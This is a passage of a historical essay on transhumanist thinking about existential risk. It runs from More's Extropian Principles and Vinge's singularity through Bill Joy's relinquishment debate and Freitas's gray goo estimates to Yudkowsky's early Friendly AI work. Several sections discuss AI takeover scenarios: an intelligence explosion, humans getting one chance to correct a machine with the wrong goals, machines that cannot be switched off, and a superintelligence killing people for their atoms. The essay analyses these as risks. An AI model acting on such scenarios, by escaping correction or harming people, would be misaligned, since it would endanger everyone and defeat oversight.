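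The finished text, *The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0* (More, 1998), has seven principles. More removed the attack on apocalyptic environmentalism and a passage about the singularity. He changed "immortality" to "indefinite life spans" and Dynamic Optimism to Practical Optimism. He also added some caution, writing that Extropians would "steer carefully between complacence and recklessness" and that they knew changes to complex systems have unintended consequences.

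Most of these changes do not reflect growing concern about technology. The warning about unintended consequences comes from a passage on reforming society, where More was arguing against central planning. The sentence about powerful technologies did not change. In one place he became more hopeful. In 1996 he expected changes that people could use to expand their opportunities, and in 1998 he expected changes that would themselves expand those opportunities.

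By version 3.11 of *Principles of Extropy* (More, 2003), the prologue had come to mention danger. More wrote that the Principles first took shape in the late 1980s as a way to view "unprecedented opportunities, challenges, and dangers". The 1996 text does not fit this description very well, and he may have been reading a later concern back into the early years. A suggestion to try again with a fresh approach had replaced the slogan "Forward! Upward! Outward!". But the sentence about careful and cautious development remained almost unchanged, and the refusal to cringe was also still there.

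More's writing therefore gives little support to the idea that attention turned to the harms in the late 1990s. His tone became less enthusiastic, but he never used the Principles to discuss how a technology might kill everyone.

### Vinge's singularity and the 1998 discussion

In the passage he cut in 1998, More had written that "some of us" expected the singularity, a time when everything would be so different, and changing so fast, that nobody today could foresee life beyond it. The idea came to the Extropians mainly from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, who set it out in a 1993 essay.

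Vinge had predecessors. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about a point in history beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good gave a reason to expect such a point. He argued that if people built a machine better than any human at every intellectual task, it could design a better machine, since designing machines is an intellectual task, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

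Vinge added a date, predicting that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence. "Shortly after," he wrote, "the human era will be ended." He thought superhuman intelligence might come from artificial intelligence, large computer networks, closer links between people and computers, or improvements to the human brain. He named physical extinction as one possible outcome for humanity.

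By 1993, an essay familiar to many Extropians had raised the prospect of human extinction. When More summarised the singularity three years later, he kept the claim that nobody could predict what would follow it but left out the possibility of extinction.

In 1998 Hanson organised a critical discussion of Vinge's idea, and the Extropy Institute published the discussion online. Bostrom, More and Sandberg were among the participants, and Vinge replied. They argued more about how suddenly superhuman machines would change the world than about whether such machines were possible.

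Whether there is an intelligence explosion depends largely on how much harder improvements become to find. Suppose machines do the research, and the first doubling of their ability takes two years. Machines that are twice as able work twice as fast, so if doublings get no harder, the next takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. The total never exceeds four years, however many doublings there are. If each doubling takes twice as much work as the one before, the extra speed only cancels the extra difficulty, and every doubling takes two years. If each takes three times as much work, the doublings take two years, then three, then four and a half, so progress slows even though the machines keep getting smarter.

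Hanson suspected that researchers make the easiest improvements first, so later ones are harder. Max More doubted that an economy full of people, laws and institutions could change as fast as its computers. This doubt may be why he dropped the singularity from the Principles that year, although he did not give a reason.

People had also been confusing the claim that change would be very fast with the claim that it would be impossible to predict, though either could be true without the other. The Transhumanist FAQ, a long list of questions and answers about the movement by Bostrom and his co-authors, later made the same point, saying that someone who thinks the future is unforeseeable has to argue for that separately.

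The speed of the transition mattered for safety. If it was slow, people might notice that a machine had the wrong goals and correct it, but if it was very fast, they might get only one attempt. A slow transition could still be dangerous, since people can watch a danger grow for decades and do nothing. Transhumanists never agreed on how fast the change would be. Bostrom reports that when he wrote his history, some of them still thought a singularity likely, while others expected no sudden change from artificial intelligence.

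### The World Transhumanist Association

Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association (WTA) in early 1998. Pearce was a British utilitarian who wanted to use drugs, and eventually genetic engineering, to abolish suffering in humans and animals. The founders wanted an association that was open to transhumanists of every political view and that academics could take seriously. The Extropians were known for their libertarian politics, and critics had accused the movement of "cultishness". The WTA was a loose network at first. After a meeting in 2001, the sociologist James Hughes became its secretary and helped give it a constitution and local groups. When Bostrom wrote his history, it had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries.

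The association had two founding documents, the Transhumanist Declaration and the FAQ. On 8 April 1998, in a message titled *Transhumanist Declaration*, Bostrom (1998) told the Extropians' list that there was now a version of the Declaration "that will have to do for now". He also tried out a new one-sentence definition of transhumanism, as the idea that technology will dramatically transform the human condition and that it is good to overcome our biological limits by rational methods. In *What Is Transhumanism?* (Bostrom, 1998), an introduction to the movement written the same year, he begins by rejecting the assumption that human nature will stay the same.

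Bostrom's definition does not mention risk, although he was already working on the doomsday argument. People may leave their fears out of a short public statement of their goals, so the omission of risk from the Extropian Principles is only weak evidence that the Extropians were not afraid.

The Declaration had 22 authors, including More, Morrow, Sandberg, Pearce and Bostrom. In an early wording, which seems to date from 1998, they described two possible tragedies. People might lose the benefits of technology through needless prohibitions, or intelligent life might go extinct in a disaster or war involving advanced technologies. If this wording was in the first version, the founders of the WTA raised the risk of extinction in their most basic document two years before Bill Joy's essay made such fears famous.

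The board of Humanity+, as the association now calls itself, adopted the present text of *The Transhumanist Declaration* in March 2009. It still carries the names of Baily, Sandberg and colleagues (1998), but various people have revised it since. Danger now has its own clause, which refers to realistic scenarios in which we lose "most, or even all, of what we hold valuable" and adds that not all change is progress. Earlier text had treated extinction as something to regret, while another clause of the present version puts the reduction of existential risks first in a list of urgent priorities that deserve heavy funding.

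The FAQ changed too. Bostrom produced the first version with help from Pearce, More, Sandberg and others, and more than fifty people commented on drafts. The second version, from 2003, asked directly whether future technologies could cause our extinction, and answered yes. It listed as possible causes nanotechnology used destructively, biological warfare, artificial intelligence, nuclear war and "something unknown". Like Reynolds, it treated accidents with replicators as less of a worry than people who would build destructive ones on purpose.

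The FAQ also called it unduly optimistic to put the chance of an existential disaster before we can become posthuman at less than 20 per cent. This is well above John Leslie's 5 per cent, but his figure was for extinction, while the FAQ also counted disasters that people survive, such as a future in which one small group controls a superintelligent machine and keeps the benefits for itself. The FAQ did not show how it reached 20 per cent, and admitted that any such estimate is partly subjective.

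Several of these passages must have been new in the second version, because they respond to Joy's essay of 2000, cite Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risk, and describe a 2002 experiment in which researchers built a working polio virus from its published genetic sequence. The general worry about extinction could well be older. According to the text, people had come to understand several of the risks clearly only in the previous two decades, which would put the change in the 1980s, when Drexler published his book.

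The WTA's documents did come to emphasise harm more, mostly after 1998, which gives some support to the order of events that Beard and Torres propose. But Bostrom and his colleagues were writing for different readers from More's, and the movement's reading list and mailing list had contained the same fears for years. Transhumanists became much readier to discuss extinction in their official statements, though it is less clear that they had only just noticed the risk.

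### The Proactionary Principle

In 2004 More proposed the Proactionary Principle, a rule for making decisions about new technologies. He had already used the word "proaction" in the 2003 Principles as another name for practical optimism. He meant the new rule as an alternative to the precautionary principle, which many environmentalists and some governments had adopted.

Under the weak form of the precautionary principle, which governments endorsed at the Rio summit in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for putting off cost-effective measures against serious harm. Under the strong form, anyone who wants to introduce a potentially harmful technology must first show that it is safe. Max More objected that this ignores the harm done by waiting. He wanted people to count the benefits lost through a restriction as fully as the damage done by a technology, to keep restrictions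 in proportion to the danger, and to value the freedom to innovate in itself. He would have placed the burden of proof mainly on those who proposed a restriction.

A hypothetical treatment uses an engineered virus to carry a repaired gene into patients' cells, and would save 100,000 lives a year. There is a one in 1,000 chance that the virus will mutate, spread and kill ten million people. Five more years of testing would cut that chance to one in 10,000.

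Under the strong precautionary principle, the developers have to wait because they can't yet show that the virus is safe, however many patients die in the meantime. Under More's principle, those deaths count too. Testing would reduce the expected deaths from an outbreak from 10,000 to 1,000, but 500,000 patients would die during the five-year delay, so doctors should start using the treatment now.

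But suppose the virus could kill everyone, which in 2004 meant more than six billion people. The testing would reduce the expected deaths from about six million to about 600,000. It would save more than five million lives and lose 500,000, so More's way of counting would also favour waiting. The principle therefore does not always favour going ahead, but it does when people leave the worst outcomes out of the sum or give them very low probabilities.

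More's further advice conflicts on the question of human extinction. He wanted people to deal with known and immediate threats before hypothetical and distant ones, and extinction remains hypothetical until it happens. But he also gave irreversible harms priority over temporary ones, and extinction is irreversible. His principle is most persuasive against the strong form of precaution. Someone who accepts only the weak form can already weigh the harms of delay, and may agree with him about most things.

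The 2003 FAQ had already made a similar calculation. About 150,000 people die every day, so it estimated that each week's delay in extending human life causes a million avoidable deaths. This estimate is too high because it includes deaths from accidents, violence and hunger, which a treatment for ageing would not prevent, and assumes that everyone would get the treatment at once, which the FAQ itself did not expect. The FAQ also argued that existential risk should come first, because getting the benefits of technology at all matters more than getting them in the best possible form.

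### Did transhumanist ideals shape the list of risks?

In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, who also co-wrote the history that dates the harms to the late 1990s, published a much broader criticism of these movements. They grouped transhumanism and Extropianism with related movements, including effective altruism and longtermism, under the acronym TESCREAL, and traced the group's ideals to early twentieth-century eugenics. They argued that these ideals lie behind both the race to build very capable AI and the fear that it will destroy us, and that this fear draws attention away from people AI systems already harm.

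The documents give some support to the part of this criticism that concerns risk. Beard and Torres point out that Bostrom's classification of existential risks includes a permanent failure to become posthuman, even if human life continues. Only someone who wants a posthuman future would put that on a list of catastrophes. The ideals may also have affected which warnings transhumanists believed. In 1996 More dismissed environmentalists who predicted doom. The 2003 FAQ took seriously the idea that nanotechnology might destroy all life, but still said that the "doomsday predictions" of the Club of Rome, which had warned in 1972 about the limits to economic growth, had consistently turned out wrong. The FAQ agreed with environmentalists that people could not go on using resources as they were, but proposed better technology as the solution.

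In 2023 Hughes and Eli Sennesh replied to an early form of the criticism, objecting that the acronym lumps together people who disagree about a great deal and ignores a long tradition of left-wing transhumanism. The history of the WTA partly supports this. Hughes wanted governments to regulate new technologies for safety and make them available to everyone, while the early Extropians wanted the state to leave people alone. On eugenics, the FAQ condemned forced sterilisation and the racial theories behind it, and defended the right of parents to choose. This answers the charge of favouring coercion, but not the objection that pursuing better human beings is wrong even when it is voluntary.

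Another reply is that people can object to human extinction without wanting a posthuman future, and that people with quite different ideals drew up much the same list. Leslie had already done so in 1996. The astronomer Martin Rees and the judge Richard Posner later wrote books about similar threats, and both rated the danger as high.

Transhumanist ideals make more difference in cases where nobody dies. If people stayed as they are now, healthy and at peace, for another million years and never found a way to become anything else, Leslie would have had no reason to call that a catastrophe, but it would be one under Bostrom's classification.

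## Bill Joy's call to give up some research, and the replies

Until 2000, most of the people who argued about the dangers of nanotechnology also hoped for its benefits. Bill Joy took the argument to a much larger audience. He had co-founded Sun Microsystems and done much of the work on Berkeley Unix, an influential operating system, and he published in *Wired*, a magazine that had promoted new technology for most of a decade. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) proposed what he called relinquishment, which meant that people would stop developing the technologies that are too dangerous and stop seeking some of the knowledge behind them.

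### What alarmed Joy

Joy dated his unease to the autumn of 1998, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil joined him and the philosopher John Searle in a hotel bar. Kurzweil expected people to become robots or merge with them, and Searle objected that robots could not be conscious. Joy had always thought of such robots as science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil, who gave him part of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*.

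The passage in the book that troubled Joy most was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and badly injured one of Joy's friends. Kaczynski predicted that people would hand over more and more decisions to machines because the machines decided better, until society became too complicated for people to run and switching the machines off would amount to suicide. Alternatively, a small elite might keep control of the machines. It would no longer need other people's work, and might let most of them die out or keep them like domestic animals. Joy learned who had written the passage only after reading it. He considered Kaczynski criminally insane, but didn't think this made the argument wrong.

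Joy's view of nanotechnology changed more slowly. He had read Drexler's *Engines of Creation* in the mid-1980s and found it calming, because a future of abundance seemed to be coming whether or not he worked all night. He also knew about the dangers, and told a Foresight Institute conference in 1989 that scientists had to worry about the ethics of their work. Then physicists persuaded him that nanotechnology might never work. In the summer of 1999, another physicist told him that circuits made from single molecules were now practical. Joy concluded that by 2030 computers might be a million times as powerful, enough for a robot as intelligent as a person, and that assemblers would probably arrive within twenty years. He reread the book and was dismayed at how little he had remembered of its discussion of the dangers.

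Of the people considered so far, Joy comes closest to the order of events that Beard and Torres propose. He enjoyed the promise of these technologies for years and saw the harms clearly in the late 1990s. But he found those harms in books by enthusiasts, and he had known about some of them since at least 1989. He also concluded that the technology should be left alone, as Beard and Torres expect of people without transhumanist hopes.

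### The argument for relinquishment

Joy was concerned with genetics, nanotechnology and robotics because he thought all three could produce things that copy themselves, such as an engineered virus, a replicator or a robot that can build robots. Unlike a bomb, which explodes only once, these could multiply after a small mistake or a single malicious act and do unlimited damage.

Joy then compared these technologies with twentieth-century weapons. Nuclear weapons required rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons tended to require large programmes. He expected the new technologies to require neither large facilities nor rare materials. "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them," he wrote. Small groups and even individuals could then do what only governments could do before.

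Joy gave no figures for this step, but a simple calculation shows why it matters. Suppose ten governments could cause a global catastrophe, and each has one chance in 1,000 of doing so in any year. The yearly risk is about 1 per cent. Now suppose a million people could do it, and each has one chance in a million per year, a thousandth of each government's chance. The yearly risk is then about 63 per cent.

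Joy also thought that the new technologies lacked the usual restraints. Governments had developed the older weapons in their own laboratories, whereas companies were competing to develop the new technologies for profit and had nothing to gain from publicising the risks. He rejected two proposals for living with the danger. One was to settle space, but most of humanity would stay behind, and the settlers might take the danger with them. The other was to build defences such as Drexler's active shields. Joy answered that a shield powerful enough to protect the living world could also attack it, and that defences against engineered organisms and robots would have side effects at least as dangerous as the threats. He concluded that relinquishment was the only realistic choice.

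To show how serious the risk was, Joy cited John Leslie's estimate of at least a 30 per cent chance of extinction, and Kurzweil's of a "better than even chance of making it through". These figures give him little support. Joy did not mention that Leslie's estimate covered the next five centuries. He took it from Leslie's book, *The End of the World*, and added that the doomsday argument would raise it substantially. But in *The end is nigh*, an article published a month before the book, Leslie had put the risk at only about 5 per cent without that argument.

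Joy's main historical example was the atomic bomb. Robert Oppenheimer led the work at Los Alamos because he feared that Hitler might get the bomb. When Germany surrendered, some of the physicists thought perhaps they should stop, but Oppenheimer argued for going on. Joy thought momentum was the most likely reason they did. After the war, Oppenheimer helped write a proposal for states to hand their nuclear weapons work to an international agency. It led to the Baruch Plan, which the United Nations received in 1946 but never adopted. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. Joy concluded that people have to decide, before they succeed, whether to stop, and that the Pugwash Conferences had started about 15 years too late.

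The history of the atomic bomb can also support Joy's opponents. The physicists began work because they believed that someone worse would build the bomb if they did not, and the Foresight Institute made the same argument against a ban. Joy replied that researchers faced no Hitler this time and were driven only by habit, profit and competition. But he also feared an arms race over the new technologies, and the failure of the Baruch Plan shows how hard it is for states that distrust each other to give up a weapon together.

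Joy's example of success was the American decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries. These weapons took enormous effort to create but would be easy to copy, so the United States was safer if nobody created them. This is a good reason for a country to stop even when its rivals carry on. The treaty that followed in 1972 is a weaker example, because the Soviet Union violated it extensively.

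Joy admitted that relinquishment would be difficult to verify. Verification would require a system like the one for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale, and inspectors would have to examine computer networks as well as laboratories. Companies would object to losing their secrets, and individuals to losing their privacy. Joy also wanted scientists to adopt an oath like the one doctors take and to report colleagues who broke it, even if they suffered greatly for it.

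If knowledge is enough to cause a catastrophe without a large facility, inspectors have almost nothing to look for. Joy's proposal makes more sense if discovering something is much harder than using it. A terrorist might be able to follow a published recipe for a plague but not invent one. Governments could then prevent the attack by stopping a few large research programmes early enough. Joy came close to saying this when he wrote that ideas, unlike uranium, can be freely copied once they are out, but he never said which programmes he would stop.

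### Kurzweil's narrower version

Kurzweil accepted most of Joy's premises but objected to his conclusion, in particular to giving up whole fields. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) wrote that ordinary laboratories would soon be able to make pathogens more destructive than an atomic bomb, and that in public debates he often ended up defending Joy against people who thought such things impossible.

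He argued that nanotechnology results from thousands of separate projects each making their products smaller, so nobody could stop it without stopping much of technology. A ban would also drive the work underground and leave terrorists with a monopoly on the expertise. And it would deprive people with cancer and other diseases of treatments because someone else might one day misuse the same methods.

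Kurzweil therefore proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment, which meant giving up specific dangerous designs rather than a whole field of research. Engineers would not build machines that could copy themselves in nature, as the Foresight Institute had proposed, or machines that carried their own instructions for copying. Other research would continue, with regulators, technical defences and more police surveillance. A terrorist could ignore this rule as easily as a broader one, but under the narrow rule law-abiding engineers would still have the skills to build a defence.

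Kurzweil cited computer viruses as evidence that defences work, since he thought the damage they did was less than a tenth of 1 per cent of the benefit people got from computers. Joy had already noted in his essay that a program copying itself can at worst take down a network, whereas a replicator could do damage in the physical world. Kurzweil replied that because computer viruses rarely kill anyone, more people are willing to release them and everyone else is relaxed about stopping them. He argued that people would respond far more vigorously to something lethal. He may be right, but average damage is a poor guide to the worst case. Engineers can restore a damaged network from copies and learn from each attack, but nobody could do either after an attack that killed everyone.

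It is unclear how much Joy and Kurzweil disagreed. Joy approved of golden rice, a crop with added vitamin A, provided its developers took care, so he can't have wanted to end genetic engineering. Kurzweil reported that the two had agreed in conversation that technology should progress, and had differed only over how much to give up. But Joy didn't make clear whether he would give up molecular electronics, which he expected to lead to both better computers and assemblers. This vagueness let Kurzweil argue against a broader proposal than the one Joy had clearly made.

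### Brown and Duguid on how societies respond

John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and the researcher Paul Duguid replied to Joy in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000). They agreed that his warning deserved attention, but argued that he had looked only at the technology and not at the people around it.

They recalled that in the 1950s enthusiasts predicted a small nuclear power plant in every home and pessimists predicted nuclear apocalypse. Both groups overlooked the protesters, regulators, worried neighbours and treaties that later slowed the industry almost to a halt. Genetically modified crops had seemed just as unstoppable a year before Joy's essay. Since then, protesters in poor countries had challenged the patents of the food company Cargill, consumers had boycotted modified foods, and the seed company Monsanto had suspended research on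 sterile seeds.

Brown and Duguid also thought that Joy had skipped the difficult steps between a first result and a disaster. They said that futurologists tend to count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million". Drexler and his colleague Ralph Merkle, who had worked with Brown and Duguid at Xerox, had simulated molecular machines on a computer, but nobody had a detailed plan for building one. They also said that robots could not learn in any significant way, and expected them to lack common sense for a long time. The remark about learning has dated badly. Joy had partly answered the general point in his essay, where he warned that the last step to a working replicator might be small and sudden, as the cloning of a mammal had seemed to most people.

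Brown and Duguid's examples support Joy more than they intended. When Monsanto suspended its research, it gave up a technology under public pressure, a small case of relinquishment. Brown and Duguid also argued that Thomas Malthus and H. G. Wells had helped to prevent the disasters they predicted by warning people about them, and that Joy was now doing the same. If so, societies adapt partly because of such warnings, so their ability to adapt is no reason to ignore the warnings.

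Their examples also involve large companies, which can lose customers, whereas a small group working in secret has no customers to boycott it. And they involve technologies that people could see in use. Opposition to nuclear power drew on the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, but a society might not survive its first accident with a replicator, so it could not count on learning from one.

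### The charge of Luddism

Some critics called Joy a neo-Luddite, after the English workers who broke machines in the early nineteenth century. He had expected this, and pointed to his 25 years of building computers and his belief that the Industrial Revolution had improved everyone's life. Brown and Duguid agreed that he was no Luddite. Calling him one also doesn't address any of his premises, as Joy himself had written about Kaczynski's argument.

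In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, the transhumanist Max More (2000) compared Joy to the theocrats and autocrats who had burned books, and complained that he had ignored years of work by the Foresight Institute and the Extropians. The complaint was only partly fair, since Joy had discussed Drexler's shields at some length. More also misdescribed the bar conversation that had prompted Joy's essay, saying that Moravec was there instead of Searle.

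More argued that relinquishment could not work because six billion people would never agree to it. People had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, even though these are terrifying and fairly easy to detect. If only some countries held back, they would leave themselves unarmed against the rest. Freitas and Merkle later quoted an example of this from Glenn Reynolds. In 1875 Britain banned private experiments with explosives and rockets, and in the Second World War German missiles fell on London "rather than the other way around". The example is poor because a ban on private experiments did not stop the British government from building its own rockets.

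More also objected on moral grounds. Billions of people suffer from diseases that these technologies might cure, and he described ageing and death as a "serial extinction" that happens every day. He accused Joy of reasoning like Pascal, who held that belief in God requires little sacrifice and might bring an infinite reward. In More's view, Joy had likewise made relinquishment look like a small sacrifice that would work, by leaving out the people who would go without cures and the near certainty that it would fail.

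More went further, writing that even if relinquishment improved the odds of survival, it might not be the right choice for people who value the free pursuit of knowledge and progress beyond human limits. Joy valued these things less. He doubted that near immortality was the best ideal and thought that societies built on concern for others might be happier. No evidence about nanotechnology could settle this disagreement. But people who choose to take the risk also take it for everyone else, and More did not explain what entitles them to do so.

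### How fast replicators could multiply

None of these critics calculated how dangerous a runaway replicator would be. The usual fear came from Drexler's figure that a manufacturing system made of molecular machines could make its own mass in about 1,000 seconds, or 17 minutes. At that rate, a single machine would double 36 times in ten hours (36,000 seconds) and become 2³⁶ machines, or about 69 billion.

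Freitas (2000) estimated in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* that the smallest workable replicator would contain about 70 million atoms and weigh 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms. At that size, 69 billion replicators would weigh about a tenth of a milligram. After 69 doublings, or 19 hours, they would weigh a tonne. After about 109 doublings, or 30 hours, they would weigh 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, as much as all the carbon in living things could supply. If the doubling continued, they would outweigh the Earth after 40 hours.

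The last figure is impossible because machines cannot outweigh the material they are made from. The fastest bacteria double every 15 to 20 minutes, about as fast as Drexler's machines would, but they have not consumed the world, because each kind can digest only certain foods under certain conditions. Judging how dangerous a replicator would be requires knowing what would stop the doubling.

### What would slow them down

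Freitas wrote his paper partly in response to Joy's essay and released it within weeks. He called the scenario global ecophagy, the eating of the living environment. In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, a mailing-list message that May, Finney (2000) said he had several concerns about the paper but thanked Freitas for bringing hard numbers to a debate that had too often relied on generalities.

Freitas thought the time needed for copying offered little protection. His smallest machine might copy itself in 100 seconds, and could then in theory use up the living world in about three hours. Distance would help a little, because machines drifting on the wind from a single point would take about a month to reach everywhere, but an attacker could cut this to 40 minutes by releasing them at a million places. A shortage of sulphur might slow some designs by a factor of up to 41, but designers could change the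 ingredients.

Energy is a stricter limit. Ordinary rock contains far too little usable energy to power such machines, so Freitas worried mainly about living matter, which supplies both carbon and fuel. He assumed that building one kilogram of machines would use about 100 megajoules. A kilogram of wood contains about 19 megajoules, so the machines would have to burn more than five kilograms of wood to build each kilogram of new machines. Freitas doubted that they could convert all the carbon in the living world using chemical energy alone.

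All the energy they used would end up as heat, and the Earth can only get rid of heat by radiating it into space. A warmer planet radiates more, so the faster the machines work, the hotter it must get. Freitas considered the final doubling, in which half of the living world is left, and calculated:

time for the last doubling = heat released ÷ (heat the Earth radiates at the new temperature − heat it receives from the Sun)

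He put the heat released at about 5 × 10²³ joules. If the planet warms by 4 degrees, it radiates about 10¹⁶ watts more than it receives from the Sun, about a thousand times the power that people generated at the time. At that rate, it would take 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 20 months, to radiate the heat away. The result depends heavily on how much energy the machines waste. Drexler thought very efficient ones might in theory need only a thousandth as much energy.

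| Average surface temperature | Last doubling at 100 megajoules per kilogram | Last doubling at 0.1 megajoules per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| 12°C (4 degrees of warming) | 20 months | 14 hours |
| 27°C | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 100°C | 12 days | 17 minutes |

Freitas knew of no design that came near the efficiency in the last column. He expected early machines to do little better than living cells, which use about 38 megajoules to fix a kilogram of carbon, so he concluded that anyone watching for the heat would have plenty of warning.

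The 20-month estimate is probably too long, however. Elsewhere in the paper, Freitas estimated that burning the entire living world would release about 10²³ joules, a fifth of the heat he assumed for the last doubling. Only half of the living world would be left to burn when that doubling began. Unless the machines had another source of energy, they could release at most about 5 × 10²² joules during it, and they could finish in about two months with the same 4 degrees of warming. This is still far slower than unchecked doubling, but it leaves much less time to respond.

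The warning would also come late in the process. In one of his examples, machines that copy themselves every 100 seconds reach the heat limit when they weigh 50 million tonnes, which is 0.001 per cent of all living matter. By his figures the first 95 doublings would take less than three hours, and the last 17 would take seven months. A defender who waited for the whole planet to warm would therefore face 50 million tonnes of machines, so defenders would need to find the first hot spots much earlier. An attacker could also avoid noticeable heat by keeping the machines slow. They would then take many years, and plants might grow back faster than the machines ate them unless they consumed somewhere between 0.4 and 10 per cent of living matter a year.

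Airborne machines would give the least warning. Freitas imagined a dust of replicators that live on sunlight and carbon dioxide and eventually blot out the Sun. After a little under two days, the dust would dim sunlight by 1 per cent, enough for existing instruments to detect, and complete darkness would come three and a half hours later. Better dust monitors might detect it at a hundred-millionth of its final amount, but at the same growth rate that would still give only about 14 hours of warning. Freitas proposed dropping 88 kilograms of defensive robots from each of a million sites, carrying fine nets that could sweep the whole atmosphere in a day. He expected the robots to catch up because the dust would stop growing exponentially once it was thick enough to shade itself.

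### Monitoring and a moratorium

Freitas recommended an immediate international moratorium on building non-biological artificial life, meaning machines that forage for materials and copy themselves without supervision. The moratorium would exempt biological research, which the NIH rules already covered, and software simulations. He also wanted satellites to watch the Earth's surface continuously for unexplained heat, and a long research programme on defences. If progress in nanotechnology later made it necessary, monitors would sample the land, sea and air directly for replicators. He estimated that inspecting every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth about once a year would take about 10²¹ microscopic robots with a combined volume of 1,000 cubic metres.

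His calculation shows that the doubling time of replicators is not enough to predict how fast they would consume the world. Under his assumptions, fast-working machines could be detected by their heat. He did not show that the heat would be harmless, and an average temperature of 27°C would itself be a catastrophe. Nor did he show that a warning would be enough, because people would also need defences at least as advanced as the attacking machines, ready in advance. Joy found this part unbelievable and, in a reply that Freitas and Merkle quote, called such a defence "so outlandishly dangerous that I can't imagine we would attempt to deploy it".

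Freitas also assumed that someone could build the replicators. He thought this would take a long, deliberate effort and was very unlikely to happen by accident, whereas Joy had feared a simple laboratory accident. If he was right, a lone terrorist could not build the first one either. But once a skilled team had published a design, much less skilled people might copy it. Freitas and Merkle themselves compared such people to teenagers who release computer viruses they could never have written.

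The paper gives no reason to worry less about Joy's other two fears, engineered disease and intelligent robots. An engineered disease could kill most people without converting much living matter, so it would produce no telltale heat, and a robot more intelligent than people could be dangerous without consuming the biosphere. Genetics was already the most advanced of the three technologies when Joy wrote, and he worried that it could produce a plague by accident, in war or through terrorism.

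### What became of relinquishment

Broad relinquishment did not become policy. In 2003, the United States passed an act to promote nanotechnology research. Joy had more influence on campaigners. In *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, Hughes (2007) credits Joy's essay with introducing many watchdog groups to dangers that futurists had discussed for decades. One of these groups, ETC, called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research, which was more than Joy had clearly asked for.

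The people who had opposed Joy were more receptive to a narrow version of his proposal. Kurzweil and Freitas both wanted to rule out machines that could forage and copy themselves in nature, and in 2004 Drexler and his co-author Chris Phoenix wrote that governments "can and should" prohibit anything resembling a dangerous self-replicating nanomachine. Drexler and Phoenix were giving up little, since by then they believed that manufacturers would never need such machines.

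Joy seems to have moved towards his critics as well. Freitas and Merkle quote him as saying in late 2003 that "these technologies won't stop themselves", and that people should do whatever they could to give "the good guys a head start". Freitas and Merkle, who are hardly neutral, present this as an admission of defeat. But a head start for the good guys is close to what Nick Bostrom had by then called differential technological development, or slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Kurzweil used similar language that autumn. The Kurzweil Library's *Promise and Peril of the 21st Century* (2003) quotes him as saying that nobody could stop these technologies and that developing defences against them was "a race".

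## The Singularity Institute and Friendly AI

In the late 1990s Eliezer Yudkowsky belonged to the Extropian mailing list and thought people should build a superintelligence as fast as they could, partly so that it would arrive before anyone had weapons made with nanotechnology. He founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to build one. Within a year he had written a book-length guide to making such a machine safe, but by the end of 2002 he had decided that he did not know enough to build one.

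The Singularity Institute is usually said to have been founded in July 2000. Beard and Torres give 2005, perhaps because the institute moved from Atlanta to California that year, but its own publications show that it existed by 2001. On 18 April 2001 Yudkowsky signed a message to the Extropians, *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (Yudkowsky, 2001), as a research fellow of the institute. The message announced a draft of his guide. The finished version of 15 June, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), described the institute as a non-profit corporation and a public charity, and invited donations. Brian and Sabine Atkins, a couple who helped to found the institute, provided the early money, and the investor Peter Thiel later became a major donor.

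### The argument for hurrying

Yudkowsky described his early views in a series of essays in September 2008. In *Raised in Technophilia* he recalls that at nine he read Jerry Pournelle's reply to Paul Ehrlich, the Club of Rome and others who expected famine and exhausted resources. He grew up thinking that people who feared technology were on the wrong side, as Max More's readers might have.

Yudkowsky did make an exception for nanotechnology, which he accepted could wipe out humanity. But in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he writes that he still thought of the singularity as invulnerable. If people survived long enough to reach it, he believed, it would be "too smart to be corrupted or lost".

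In 1997 he worked out an argument for this, which he reconstructs in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. He reasoned that even if there is only one chance in ten that anything matters, people can act as if something does, because if nothing matters, every choice is worth zero and building a superintelligence is no better or worse than not building it. Philosophers have failed for 2,500 years to say what matters, so people need a more intelligent mind to find out. If that mind then killed everyone, either this would be the right thing to do, or nothing would be right, in which case building it could not have been wrong.

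Yudkowsky had assumed that any mind clever enough to discover what is right would feel bound to do it. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he identifies this assumption as the flaw in the argument. A machine could know exactly what people mean by "right" and have no goal that depends on it. The argument therefore leaves out the possibility that a machine kills everyone for reasons unconnected with right and wrong, perhaps to use their atoms for something else.

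These recollections date from eleven years later, and Yudkowsky warns that he doesn't trust his memory and could not bear to reread his old writing. But they agree on the main point with his 1996 essay "Staring into the Singularity", in which he wrote that people's sole responsibility was to produce something smarter than themselves.

### How he changed his mind

In September 2000, soon after the institute was founded, Yudkowsky told the Extropians that he was taking a little time off from a paper on how to program a superhuman AI to write a small supplement on Friendly AI. By April 2001 the supplement was more than twice as long as the rest of the paper.

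Yudkowsky began working on Friendly AI as a contingency plan. He still expected a superintelligence to work out what was right and do it, but he wanted a fallback in case there was no right answer to find. Having one made it easier for him to admit that he might have been wrong, and he gradually raised his estimate of that probability. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* he compares this to an army's rearguard action, because he gave up ground only when forced to and kept finding new reasons for the same plan. He dropped a 1999 scheme for an open-source project that would try every promising approach to AI at once. But he still wanted the institute to start programming as soon as it could afford to, and he still argued against relinquishment.

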